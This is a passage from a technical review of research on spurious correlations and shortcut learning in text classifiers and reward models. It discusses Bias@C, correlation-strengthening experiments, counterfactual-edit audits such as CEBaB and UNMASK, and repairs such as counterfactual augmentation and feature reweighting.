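Deleting negative reviews about food strengthens the correlation. Deleting reviews at random from the larger groups removes the correlation, because half of the reviews about food and half of the others are then positive. If the model trained on the strengthened version gets more negative food reviews wrong than the model trained on the balanced version, the first model has probably learned to treat mentions of food as a sign that a review is positive.

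After the deletions, the strengthened version has 900 reviews, 67% of them positive, and the balanced one has 600, half of them positive. This difference in size or base rate could cause some of the difference in errors. Training another model on a random 600 of the original reviews would show how much the loss of data matters.

### Bias@C

Zhou and colleagues compare errors with a measure they call Bias@C, where C is the concept. Suppose that a classifier gets these shares of the reviews right:

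| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 95% | 80% |
| Does not mention food | 85% | 90% |

If food made no difference to the classifier, its accuracy within each column should be about the same in both rows. Let Δ₁ be the change in accuracy that comes with food among positive reviews, and Δ₀ the change among negative ones. Here Δ₁ = 95 − 85 = 10 and Δ₀ = 80 − 90 = −10, so

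Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀ = 20 percentage points.

A positive score means the concept shifts the classifier's predictions towards "positive", and a negative score means it shifts them towards "negative". Subtracting one label's change in accuracy from the other's cancels out any difficulty that affects both labels equally. If food reviews were harder to classify and accuracy fell by 10 points for both labels, Bias@C would be zero.

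The score is easier to interpret as a change in predictions. In the example, food raises the share of positive reviews that the model classifies as positive from 85% to 95%, and the share of negative reviews that it classifies as positive from 10% to 20%. Bias@C is the sum of the two increases, so a score of 20 means an average increase of 10 percentage points. A model that classified every food review as positive and every other review as negative would score 200, the maximum.

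In this example, accuracy alone would not show that the classifier is biased toward predicting "positive" on food reviews. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it gets 87.5% right both on reviews that mention food and on reviews that don't, because the gain on positive food reviews offsets the loss on negative ones.

For datasets with more than two labels, Bias@C averages the difference over every pair of labels. With ratings from 0 to 4, the average is 0.4Δ₄ + 0.2Δ₃ − 0.2Δ₁ − 0.4Δ₀. Δ₂ cancels out, so a concept could sharply reduce a model's accuracy on reviews rated 2 without affecting the score.

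### Fine-tuning with a stronger correlation

Zhou and colleagues took two models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on each task, using five datasets. The models were DistilBERT, a compact 2019 version of BERT, and Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from 2023.

| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Shoe | Rating, 5 levels | 70,117 | Size, colour, style |
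| IMDB | Film-review sentiment | 14,956 | Acting, comedy, music |
| Yelp | Business-review sentiment | 34,184 | Food, price, service |
| CEBaB | Rating, 5 levels | 7,350 | Service, food, ambiance |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2,393 | Country, history |

CEBaB has human concept labels. For the other datasets, GPT-3.5 listed the concepts in each text, the researchers chose frequent ones that they thought should not affect the answer, and GPT-3.5 then labelled every text for those concepts. The researchers checked GPT-3.5's labels against human annotators only for the service concept in CEBaB, where it did nearly as well as the annotators. It may do worse on vaguer concepts such as style.

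The experiments strengthened a correlation by deleting the texts that had the concept and the less common label. Ratings of 3 and 4 counted as positive, and lower ratings as negative. The table gives Bias@C for eight of the 14 concepts. The strengthened data favoured the positive label, or "yes" in BoolQ, except for service in Yelp, where only negative reviews about service remained.

| Concept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, strengthened | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, strengthened |
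|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, CEBaB | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Service, CEBaB | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| Colour, shoes | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Style, shoes | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| Music, IMDB | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Food, Yelp | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Service, Yelp | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| History, BoolQ | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 |

DistilBERT's score moved in the direction of the strengthened correlation for 11 of the 12 review concepts, with an average shift of 6.3 points across all 12. This is good evidence that DistilBERT learns shortcuts from concepts as well as from single words. For Llama 2, the average shift was only 1.8 points.

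Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Zhou and colleagues updated all of DistilBERT's weights but trained Llama 2 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Llama 2 was also better at the tasks to begin with. On BoolQ, after training on the original data, DistilBERT correctly answered only about 58% of a balanced set of history questions, where guessing would get 50%. A model that can barely do a task loses little accuracy by relying on a shortcut, which may be why DistilBERT's Bias@C for history reached 50.63.

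Strengthening the correlations also made DistilBERT less accurate. On review texts that contained the concept, with labels balanced, its average accuracy fell from 79.38% to 74.31%. On texts without the concept, it fell from 78.08% to 76.56%. About 90% of the drop on texts with the concept came from the two datasets with five ratings. For food in CEBaB, accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on reviews that mention food, but it also fell from 69% to 61% on reviews that do not. The loss of training data probably explains some of both declines.

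### Bias without a learned shortcut

The IMDB results for music conflict with Zhou and colleagues' explanation. DistilBERT scored 12.07 for music after training on the original reviews, the highest of the 12 review concepts, which they attribute to the imbalance between positive and negative reviews that mention music. If so, deleting all the negative reviews that mention music from the training data should have raised the score, but it fell to 8.25, close to the 7.71 from training on balanced data.

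Chance could account for part of this. If the test set had 100 positive and 100 negative reviews about music, and the classifier got 90% of each right, Bias@C would have a standard error of about 4 points. Retraining the model from a different random starting point would add variation. Zhou and colleagues report one figure for each condition and no margins of error, so small differences in their tables may be due to chance.

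The reviews themselves could also produce a high score. A critic who dislikes a film may still praise its music, which makes the review harder to recognise as negative than one containing only complaints. In a positive review, praise for the music makes the label clearer. An imperfect classifier might therefore do better on positive reviews about music than on negative ones, even if it had learned no link between music and praise.

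The same problem is clearer for style in shoe reviews. DistilBERT scored 11.56 on the original data and still scored 9.79 after training on balanced data. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues prompted with balanced examples and did not fine-tune, scored 11.58. Most of the effect cannot come from the imbalance in the shoe dataset. It could come from differences in difficulty, or from an association between style and approval that the models learned in earlier training.

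Comparing two versions of a model is therefore more informative than a single score, because subtracting the balanced model's score from that of the model trained on strengthened data largely removes the effect of the test texts. For DistilBERT, the difference is 12.5 points for colour, 4.0 for style and 0.5 for music. Of the three concepts, colour became a shortcut most readily, although its score of 1.38 on the original data had suggested little risk.

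### Correlations in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled examples before each test text. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept all had one label and the four without it had the other. In the balanced prompts, the concept was uncorrelated with the label. They repeated each test with three different selections of examples and averaged the results.

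The biased prompts had smaller effects than fine-tuning. The value for the food concept in CEBaB rose from 0.66 with balanced prompts to 3.24 with biased ones, while DistilBERT's rose from −0.71 to 14.94. No review concept moved by more than 3.6 points, and a few moved slightly in the wrong direction. Average accuracy on texts with the concept fell only from 76.80% to 76.42%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that eight examples are too few to form a strong shortcut. GPT-3.5 is also far more capable than DistilBERT and could already recognise sentiment without examples, so the comparison does not show that prompts are generally safer than fine-tuning.

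### Removing the correlation

Zhou and colleagues tried three repairs on the eight review concepts for which DistilBERT's Bias@C exceeded 1 on the original data. The first was downsampling, which deletes texts with the more common label until the labels are balanced. The second kept all the data and added counterfactual texts with the scarcer label. They made these by asking GPT-3.5 to insert the concept into a text that lacked it, without changing the sentiment. For instance, it added a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices to a negative review of a zoo.

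In the 1,000 restaurant reviews, balancing the food reviews this way would take 300 new negative ones. GPT-3.5 could write them by adding a mention of food to each of the 300 negative reviews that lack one. The classifier would then train on both versions of each review, both labeled negative.

The third repair was to mask the ten words most closely associated with each concept.

| Training data | DistilBERT, 8 concepts | Llama 2, 10 concepts |
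|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 4.19 |
| Downsampled | 3.43 | 3.91 |
| Counterfactuals added | 2.74 | 2.90 |
| Associated words masked | 4.41 | 2.98 |

The table shows the mean absolute value of Bias@C. Counterfactuals worked best for DistilBERT and raised its average accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%. Masking left about 90% of the bias.

Two details weaken the case for counterfactuals. Nearly half of DistilBERT's improvement came from music, the concept that responded strangely to a stronger correlation. For Llama 2, masking did about as well as adding counterfactuals, although Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as similar for both models. Llama 2's score for music rose from 5.35 to 8.01 with counterfactuals and fell to 2.68 with masking.

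If part of the Bias@C score comes from the test texts, no repair is likely to bring it to zero. The score for style, for example, stayed above 9 for both models under every repair. The generated sentences could also introduce a new clue. If most of the negative reviews about food contain a sentence with GPT-3.5's typical phrasing, a model could learn to associate that phrasing with negative sentiment, and a test set of human reviews would not reveal it.

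### How often a model must see the pattern

Zhou and colleagues compared only a few strengths of correlation for each concept. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) varied the strength in smaller steps, using actors' names in IMDB reviews. They placed one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, then fine-tuned the 2019 language model GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews. To test the model, they put each name into reviews with the opposite label.

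When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training data (about 72 reviews), accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "bad" actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with a swapped name. Even 0.1% (about 25 reviews) had a substantial effect. Only the name differed between the versions of each test review, so difficulty cannot explain these results, though it might explain the score for music.

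Eshuijs and colleagues also tested an imperfect correlation. At a frequency of 0.1%, they let each name appear with its usual label only 80% of the time, the same share as for food in the invented reviews. Accuracy still dropped by 4 points when a name appeared with a different label.

An auditor who looked only at the concepts with the highest phi or mutual information would miss a name that could reverse a third of the model's correct answers. The name appears in 0.3% of reviews, all of them positive, and has a phi of about 0.05 and mutual information of about 0.003 bits. Food has a phi of 0.41 and mutual information of 0.12 bits.

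A broad concept probably needs more examples than a name does, because its wording varies. Eshuijs and colleagues also cut each review to two sentences, which left less genuine evidence of sentiment, and the model averaged only 77% on the original names. Sentiment is easier to recognise in Yelp reviews, and when Zhou and colleagues deleted every negative review about food, DistilBERT's Bias@C rose by only half a point. A model's reliance on a correlation seems to depend on how well it can classify the text without it, as well as on the number of examples.

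In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, a different group, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), tested concepts directly. The task was to predict a beer's rating for palate, or how it feels in the mouth. The researchers attached a second review, about either aroma or appearance, to each palate review. In one experiment, the attached review was more likely to be about aroma when the palate rating was higher, whether that review was positive or negative. In another, the attached review was always about aroma and gave it the same rating as the palate. They then reversed each pattern in a second test set and measured the drop in macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight.

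| Model | Drop when mention of aroma predicts the rating | Drop when opinion of aroma predicts the rating |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.128 | 0.211 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.019 | 0.089 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.019 | 0.226 |

The mere mention of aroma misled BERT but had little effect on the Llama models. The opinion of aroma was a much stronger shortcut for Llama 3 than for the older Llama 2. This second test is severe because the two ratings always matched in training, so the labels alone could not show which one the model was supposed to predict. The larger drop for Llama 3 may reflect that ambiguity more than a general weakness.

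The researchers also weakened the correlations to 80% and 60% of their full strength. The drops became smaller in most cases for both BERT and the Llama models. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes the same relationship in image classifiers, which learn a shortcut more easily when it predicts the label more reliably.

*LoRA Users Beware* covers the extreme case of deliberate manipulation. It adds a single date to training texts of a chosen class before fine-tuning with LoRA. In the most extreme condition, a model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 texts to the class linked with the date, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the manipulation. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA therefore doesn't protect against shortcuts, even though Llama 2 resisted most of the concept correlations in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

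### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on ordinary text classifiers comes from models released between 2019 and 2024. More recent experiments tend to use language models that write answers, where the correlation can be between any two properties of the training texts.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Either 10% or 90% of the training examples contained a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers to questions about a document. Combining three Llama models, nine patterns, three training methods and the two proportions gave 162 trained models.

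Raising the proportion from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, but on some mathematics tasks accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Accuracy on document questions fell most when the correct answer in the affected examples was always "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate correct answers, scored about 40% to 48% on several document tasks, compared with 30% to 34% for methods that learn from both good and bad answers. In mathematics, the methods that learn from both scored higher.

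These figures are a weaker test of shortcuts than they seem. Every condition included the pattern, so the effect of raising its share from zero to 10% is unknown. Shuieh and colleagues also measured task accuracy rather than how often the models used the pattern. A model that adds a needless date to a correct answer has learned the correlation but may still be scored as correct.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on CEBaB with a stronger correlation than in the earlier design. They kept only reviews that mention ambiance and have a rating of 3 or 4, and reviews that do not mention it and have a lower rating. They then tested the model on reviews with the correlation reversed. The equivalent training set for the 1,000 restaurant reviews would leave out both minority groups, so that food predicts the label perfectly.

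Their repair left this training data unchanged and added an instruction to each training prompt, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. They left the instruction out at test time. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. The proposed explanation is that when a model already follows the instruction, training does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. Instructions that named the wrong concept worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from changing the prompt.

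The method has two drawbacks for an auditor. Someone must identify the correlation first, and when a prompt told the trained model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinary model. Wichers and colleagues made the shortcut unusually obvious by listing each review's concepts in the prompt. In a second experiment, with food as the concept, they left out those lists, and the method still beat the alternatives they tried.

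Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tried to find the correlation without specifying it in advance. They fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model most where the model had predicted the data poorly. A model has already learned something about finance, but it has no basis for predicting that financial advice will come with one political slant.

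If the slant in the training data is more surprising and more uniform than the task itself, it should dominate the change in the model's weights. Researchers fine-tuned the model once, found the main direction of change in each set of weights, and discarded the fine-tuned model. They then retrained the original model while blocking changes in those directions. This more than halved the political drift and improved the financial advice. The method depends on the slant being surprising and uniform enough, and a mild correlation between food and praise might not be, because a model could already expect it.

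Ordinary datasets also seem to leave recognisable correlations in a model, even when nobody has artificially strengthened those correlations. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on several datasets together, then again with one dataset left out, and measured how closely each model associated a list of keywords with each label. The difference between the two models' associations was always more similar to the associations of a model trained only on the missing dataset than to those of models trained on the others. These associations could include legitimate signs of the label as well as spurious ones, so the result shows that a dataset's particular associations remain when it is mixed with others, but not how many errors they cause.

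## Editing the concept out of a text to test a trained model

Retraining a model on altered data can show that a correlation can become a shortcut. But an auditor often has one trained classifier and wants to know whether it uses the concept. Comparing its results on texts with and without the concept is not enough, because those texts also differ in other ways.

Even a classifier that ignores food and makes no mistakes would label a larger share of food reviews positive than of other reviews, because a larger share of them are positive. Comparing only reviews with the same task label removes this gap, but the reviews can still differ in how hard they are to classify. Such differences may explain DistilBERT's high score for music in film reviews.

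In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a sentiment classifier and film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They varied how strongly review length correlated with positive sentiment in the test reviews. The classifier stayed the same, but the gap between its average scores for long and short reviews grew with the correlation. When they had GPT-4o rewrite each review to a different length and compared the classifier's scores for the versions, the estimated effect of length was close to zero.

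A counterfactual edit changes the concept in a text but leaves the rest of the text and the correct task label unchanged. The auditor then runs the classifier on both versions. If the classifier labels a complaint about a Thai steak positive and the same complaint about a cabaret act negative, the mention of food changed the prediction. The test checks for counterfactual invariance in one pair of texts at a time.

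### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues had crowd workers make edits of this kind. They gave each worker a review from the booking site OpenTable and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing it. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal.

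Because people rated both versions, we can compare how much an edit changes a prediction with how much it should. For a review x and its edited version x′, the edit's effect on a classifier f is f(x′) − f(x). Averaging this over many pairs gives the effect of the concept. The table shows the average effect of turning a negative opinion into a positive one.

| Aspect | Change in human rating, stars | Change in BERT's rating, stars |
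|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's effects align well with the human ones for food and noise, but they are about 45% larger for service and 37% larger for ambiance. Abraham and colleagues describe BERT's effects as well aligned with the human ones, without this distinction. The human figures cover the whole dataset, so if BERT's come only from held-out reviews, the choice of texts may explain part of the difference.

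CEBaB is less useful for testing whether a classifier treats any mention of food as praise, because deleting opinions about the food also changes the human rating. Deleting praise lowered the rating by 1.02 stars on average, and deleting a complaint raised it by 1.37.

Human edits are expensive, so Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to check whether other methods could estimate the same effects without them. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which compares a review with another real review that has the desired aspect labels.

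Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short and simple, that it covers only four concepts, and that a worker's rewrite only approximates what the reviewer would have written. They instead generate both versions of each text. For CVs, for example, they specify how an applicant's characteristics depend on one another, change one characteristic, and have a language model write the CV before and after the change with all the random inputs held fixed. The pairs are exact for this artificial process, but they show only how a classifier handles generated texts. Changing one characteristic can also change others that depend on it, so the method measures a concept's total influence rather than the effect of its mention alone.

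### From a candidate rule to a tested shortcut

All of these edits start from a concept that someone has chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, also searches for the patterns to edit. For MNLI, they gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40 and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. They withheld the task labels so that GPT-4o could not use them to choose patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.

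One such rule is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, including "never", "not" and "didn't". The odds ratio of 2.86 is for the whole rule, although the paper's introduction gives it for "never" alone.

| Step | Rules left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes rules | 625 |
| Remove duplicates and near-identical descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Merge similar rules that match mostly the same texts | 172 |
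| Test, replicate and select | 10 |

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code by judging whether each rule's results on sample texts fit the description. If they don't, GPT-4o rewrites the rule. The remaining rules go through Fisher's test and the replication on held-out data. The method then drops any rule that matches more than 90% of the texts with the associated label, because such a rule may simply define the label. It ranks the rest by a score that gives equal weight to the log odds ratio, the share of the label's texts that match the rule, and the share of matching texts that have the label.

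The trained classifier is first used at this point, to screen the rules on texts where the cue and the correct label disagree. In the restaurant data, these would be the 100 negative reviews that mention food. The rule passes if the classifier labels them positive significantly more often than it does reviews that don't mention food. This step still compares different texts, so Ravuru and Srivastava use it only to decide which rules are worth the effort of editing. On MNLI, all ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

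GPT-4o then rewrites texts that match a rule and have the label associated with that rule. Running the rule's code on the new version checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being shown the intended answer, which checks that the correct label still applies. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

For each accepted pair, the effect is the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

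Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

If the probability of contradiction falls from 90% to 78%, Δp is −12 percentage points. A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. The test uses only the change within each pair, so differences in difficulty between texts do not affect the average.

### Results for inference and toxicity

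By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. The conclusions were the same across three training runs of each model, though every run used the same edited texts.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, points | Pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
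| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
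| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The Δp column appears to describe BERT, since RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used. The ten patterns represent fewer than ten separate shortcuts, because three are different thresholds for word overlap and six involve negations or absolute words such as "always".

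A strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as proof, is weak evidence for this. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drops for two patterns that BERT is judged to use, but it is based on fewer pairs. With only 27 pairs, a test at the 5% level had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and the method uses a stricter 1% level. An 80% chance at the 5% level would have required about 80 pairs. It therefore remains unclear whether BERT uses the pattern.

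On CivilComments, both models used all ten patterns the method selected, and the effects were much larger. Six of the patterns contain identity terms, and together they cover all the identities that human annotators had labelled in the dataset except "male" and "female" (six of eight), although the search had no access to those labels. When GPT-4o removed racial or ethnic identifiers from toxic comments, the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned fell by 48.5 points on average, even though the edits were supposed to leave the comments just as toxic.

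Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, at 66.8 points. A toxicity classifier should use insults as evidence, so relying on them is not a fault in itself.

### When removing a word changes nothing

The same method found no pattern that BERT used on sentiment data. The search again selected ten patterns in each of two film-review datasets. All were lists of words like "terrible" or "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the patterns in SST-2, a set of short sentences, and eight in IMDB appeared in enough texts to test. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB, and none of the changes was significant.

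Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and treat it as a sign that their test works, because sentiment words are part of the task and not shortcuts. But insults are just as much a part of toxicity detection, and the test gave a very large effect for them. Ravuru and Srivastava also suggest that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. It is hard to believe that a sentiment classifier ignores "terrible", and the test could return zero even if the classifier uses the word.

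One reason is that a review may contain several cues. Suppose each negative word multiplies the odds of a negative label by 9, starting from even odds. In a review with one such word, the classifier is 90% sure that the review is negative, and removing the word lowers this to 50%. In a review with four, removing one lowers the probability from 99.98% to 99.86%. The classifier uses the word in the same way in both reviews, but the drop is 40 points in the first and about 0.1 in the second. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem for a classifier that simply adds up evidence.

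IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so they often contain more cues than the classifier needs. SST-2 sentences average only 19, and the editing instructions may matter more there. The edited sentence has to stay negative, so GPT-4o must express the same opinion in other words, and the classifier may respond to those just as strongly. The zero result shows that BERT does not depend on one particular wording. These sentiment results also come from a single training run of one model.

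### Concepts that a rule misses

Code makes the test repeatable but limits the search to patterns that code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style.

A rule can also miss some forms of a concept it covers, such as negation. In one example, the premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o replaced "neither" with "cannot" and "no one knows" with "unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the rule no longer matches because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The new hypothesis is still a negation, so a classifier that relies on negation in general could still use it, and the test may underestimate that reliance.

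A language model could detect broader concepts, but with some loss of accuracy. Qwen3-32B agreed with code 93.9% of the time on ten simple patterns that the code could check exactly, but only 84.8% on rules that combined conditions.

### What else an edit changes

An edit intended to change one concept usually changes other things too. In UNMASK, this is partly deliberate, because GPT-4o removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text. If a comment contains both an insult and a racial term, and removing both lowers the probability of toxicity by 60 points, UNMASK attributes all 60 points to each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call their figures upper limits on each pattern's contribution. Interjections appeared to lower BERT's probability of toxicity by 24.3 points, but when GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

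An edit can also change the correct label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, a graduate-level reviewer found that 45 of 50 MNLI edits and 49 of 50 CivilComments edits had kept the correct label. The five failures on MNLI were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Even so, if one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction would drop by 10 points on average, more than most of the drops for contradiction patterns in the table. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the failures were subtle and some of the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions. On CivilComments, an error rate of one in 50 could not produce drops of 24 to 67 points.

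The original texts also came from the classifiers' training data, but the edited versions did not. Classifiers tend to assign a higher probability to the correct label for texts they were trained on, so almost any edit might lower that probability. Comparing these edits with irrelevant ones would show how large this effect is, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not make this comparison.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much such a baseline can change a test's conclusion. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. Without this comparison, the first result could have been mistaken for gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported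 effects of patients' demographics and writing style. When they compared these effects with those of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text, only five of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. On Bias in Bios, however, their method still detected a clear gender bias in how models classified occupations.

An auditor of the restaurant classifier could therefore make two new versions of each food review, one with the mentions of food removed and one with an unrelated change of similar length. If the probability of a positive label falls by 6 percentage points in the first version and 2 in the second, removing the food accounts for about 4 points of the drop.

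A paraphrase baseline measures how a classifier reacts to rewording in general, but the rewriter can also make specific unintended changes. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos whatever else it is changing, so comparing an original with its rewrite partly measures the effect of typos. To avoid this, Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o remove the concept and then put it back, and they compare the two rewrites, neither of which has typos.

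In one test, researchers added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. The first letter should not affect the score. With a single rewrite, beginning with a vowel appeared to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

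Rewriting twice works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) describes a case where they probably are not. Removing a negation can sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", while adding one can weaken it, as when "one-of-a-kind" becomes "not ordinary". Two language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of such edits to Amazon reviews as wrong, even though every edit had passed an earlier check.

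That check required two other language models to approve each edit. When Klein tested it against CEBaB's human labels, it raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94% but also rejected half of the correct edits. Identity terms were even harder to edit. When Klein replaced terms for Muslims or LGBTQ people in CivilComments with terms such as "Christian" or "straight", both models approved only 13% of the swaps. For swaps from "Christian" to "Muslim", they approved 29%. A swap can change what a comment claims, for example when the comment says a baker discriminated against a gay couple and the edit makes the couple straight. Strict checking can therefore leave an unrepresentative set of texts, and a classifier may behave differently on those than on the rest.

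### Length, lists and refusals in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their search on RewardBench2, without testing any model. The benchmark has six parts, each with prompts and pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

| Part | Pattern in the response | Usual outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
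| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the sixth part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. The highest odds ratio overall was 161, for refusals of prompts that involve personal information. Some of these patterns are legitimate, since a model often should refuse such requests, but the link between a stock phrase and good mathematics is harder to defend. Because RewardBench2 is a test set, these correlations indicate how a reward model could gain or lose points without judging quality.

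In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They produced the pairs by double rewriting, using about 100 questions per feature. Four reward models, three language models acting as judges, and three people per pair compared the answers. The models preferred the answer with the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

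The size of a correlation in the training data poorly predicted how often the reward models disagreed with people. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. But the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the edited pairs for lists, compared with more than half for jargon. People also liked the lists, so the stronger correlation mostly reflected a real preference.

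### Repairing a classifier with the discovered rules

The rules that pass the edit test can also divide the training data into groups. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of texts from each combination of pattern and task label. DFR normally needs human labels for these groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava use their rules to assign them.

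On CivilComments, they measured BERT's worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two task labels.

| Treatment of BERT | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.97% |
| DFR, groups from the ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% |
| DFR, groups from high-PMI words that passed the statistical tests | 68.19% |
| DFR, groups from the discovered rules | 71.84% |
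| DFR, hand-labelled groups (published result) | 70.1% |

The discovered groups did about as well as the hand-labelled ones, scoring 71.84% against 70.1%. The small lead isn't clear evidence that they did better, because the 70.1% comes from an earlier paper and the 71.84% varied by about 2 points between training runs. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Identity labels were needed only to measure the repair's success.

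The edit test added little to this result. Using all ten rules gave 70.67%, and leaving out the interjection rule, which had failed the stricter test, raised this by only 1.17 points, less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain over the high-PMI words seems to come from searching for better patterns. The ten highest-PMI words were all insults, so they did not identify any of the groups the classifier treated badly.

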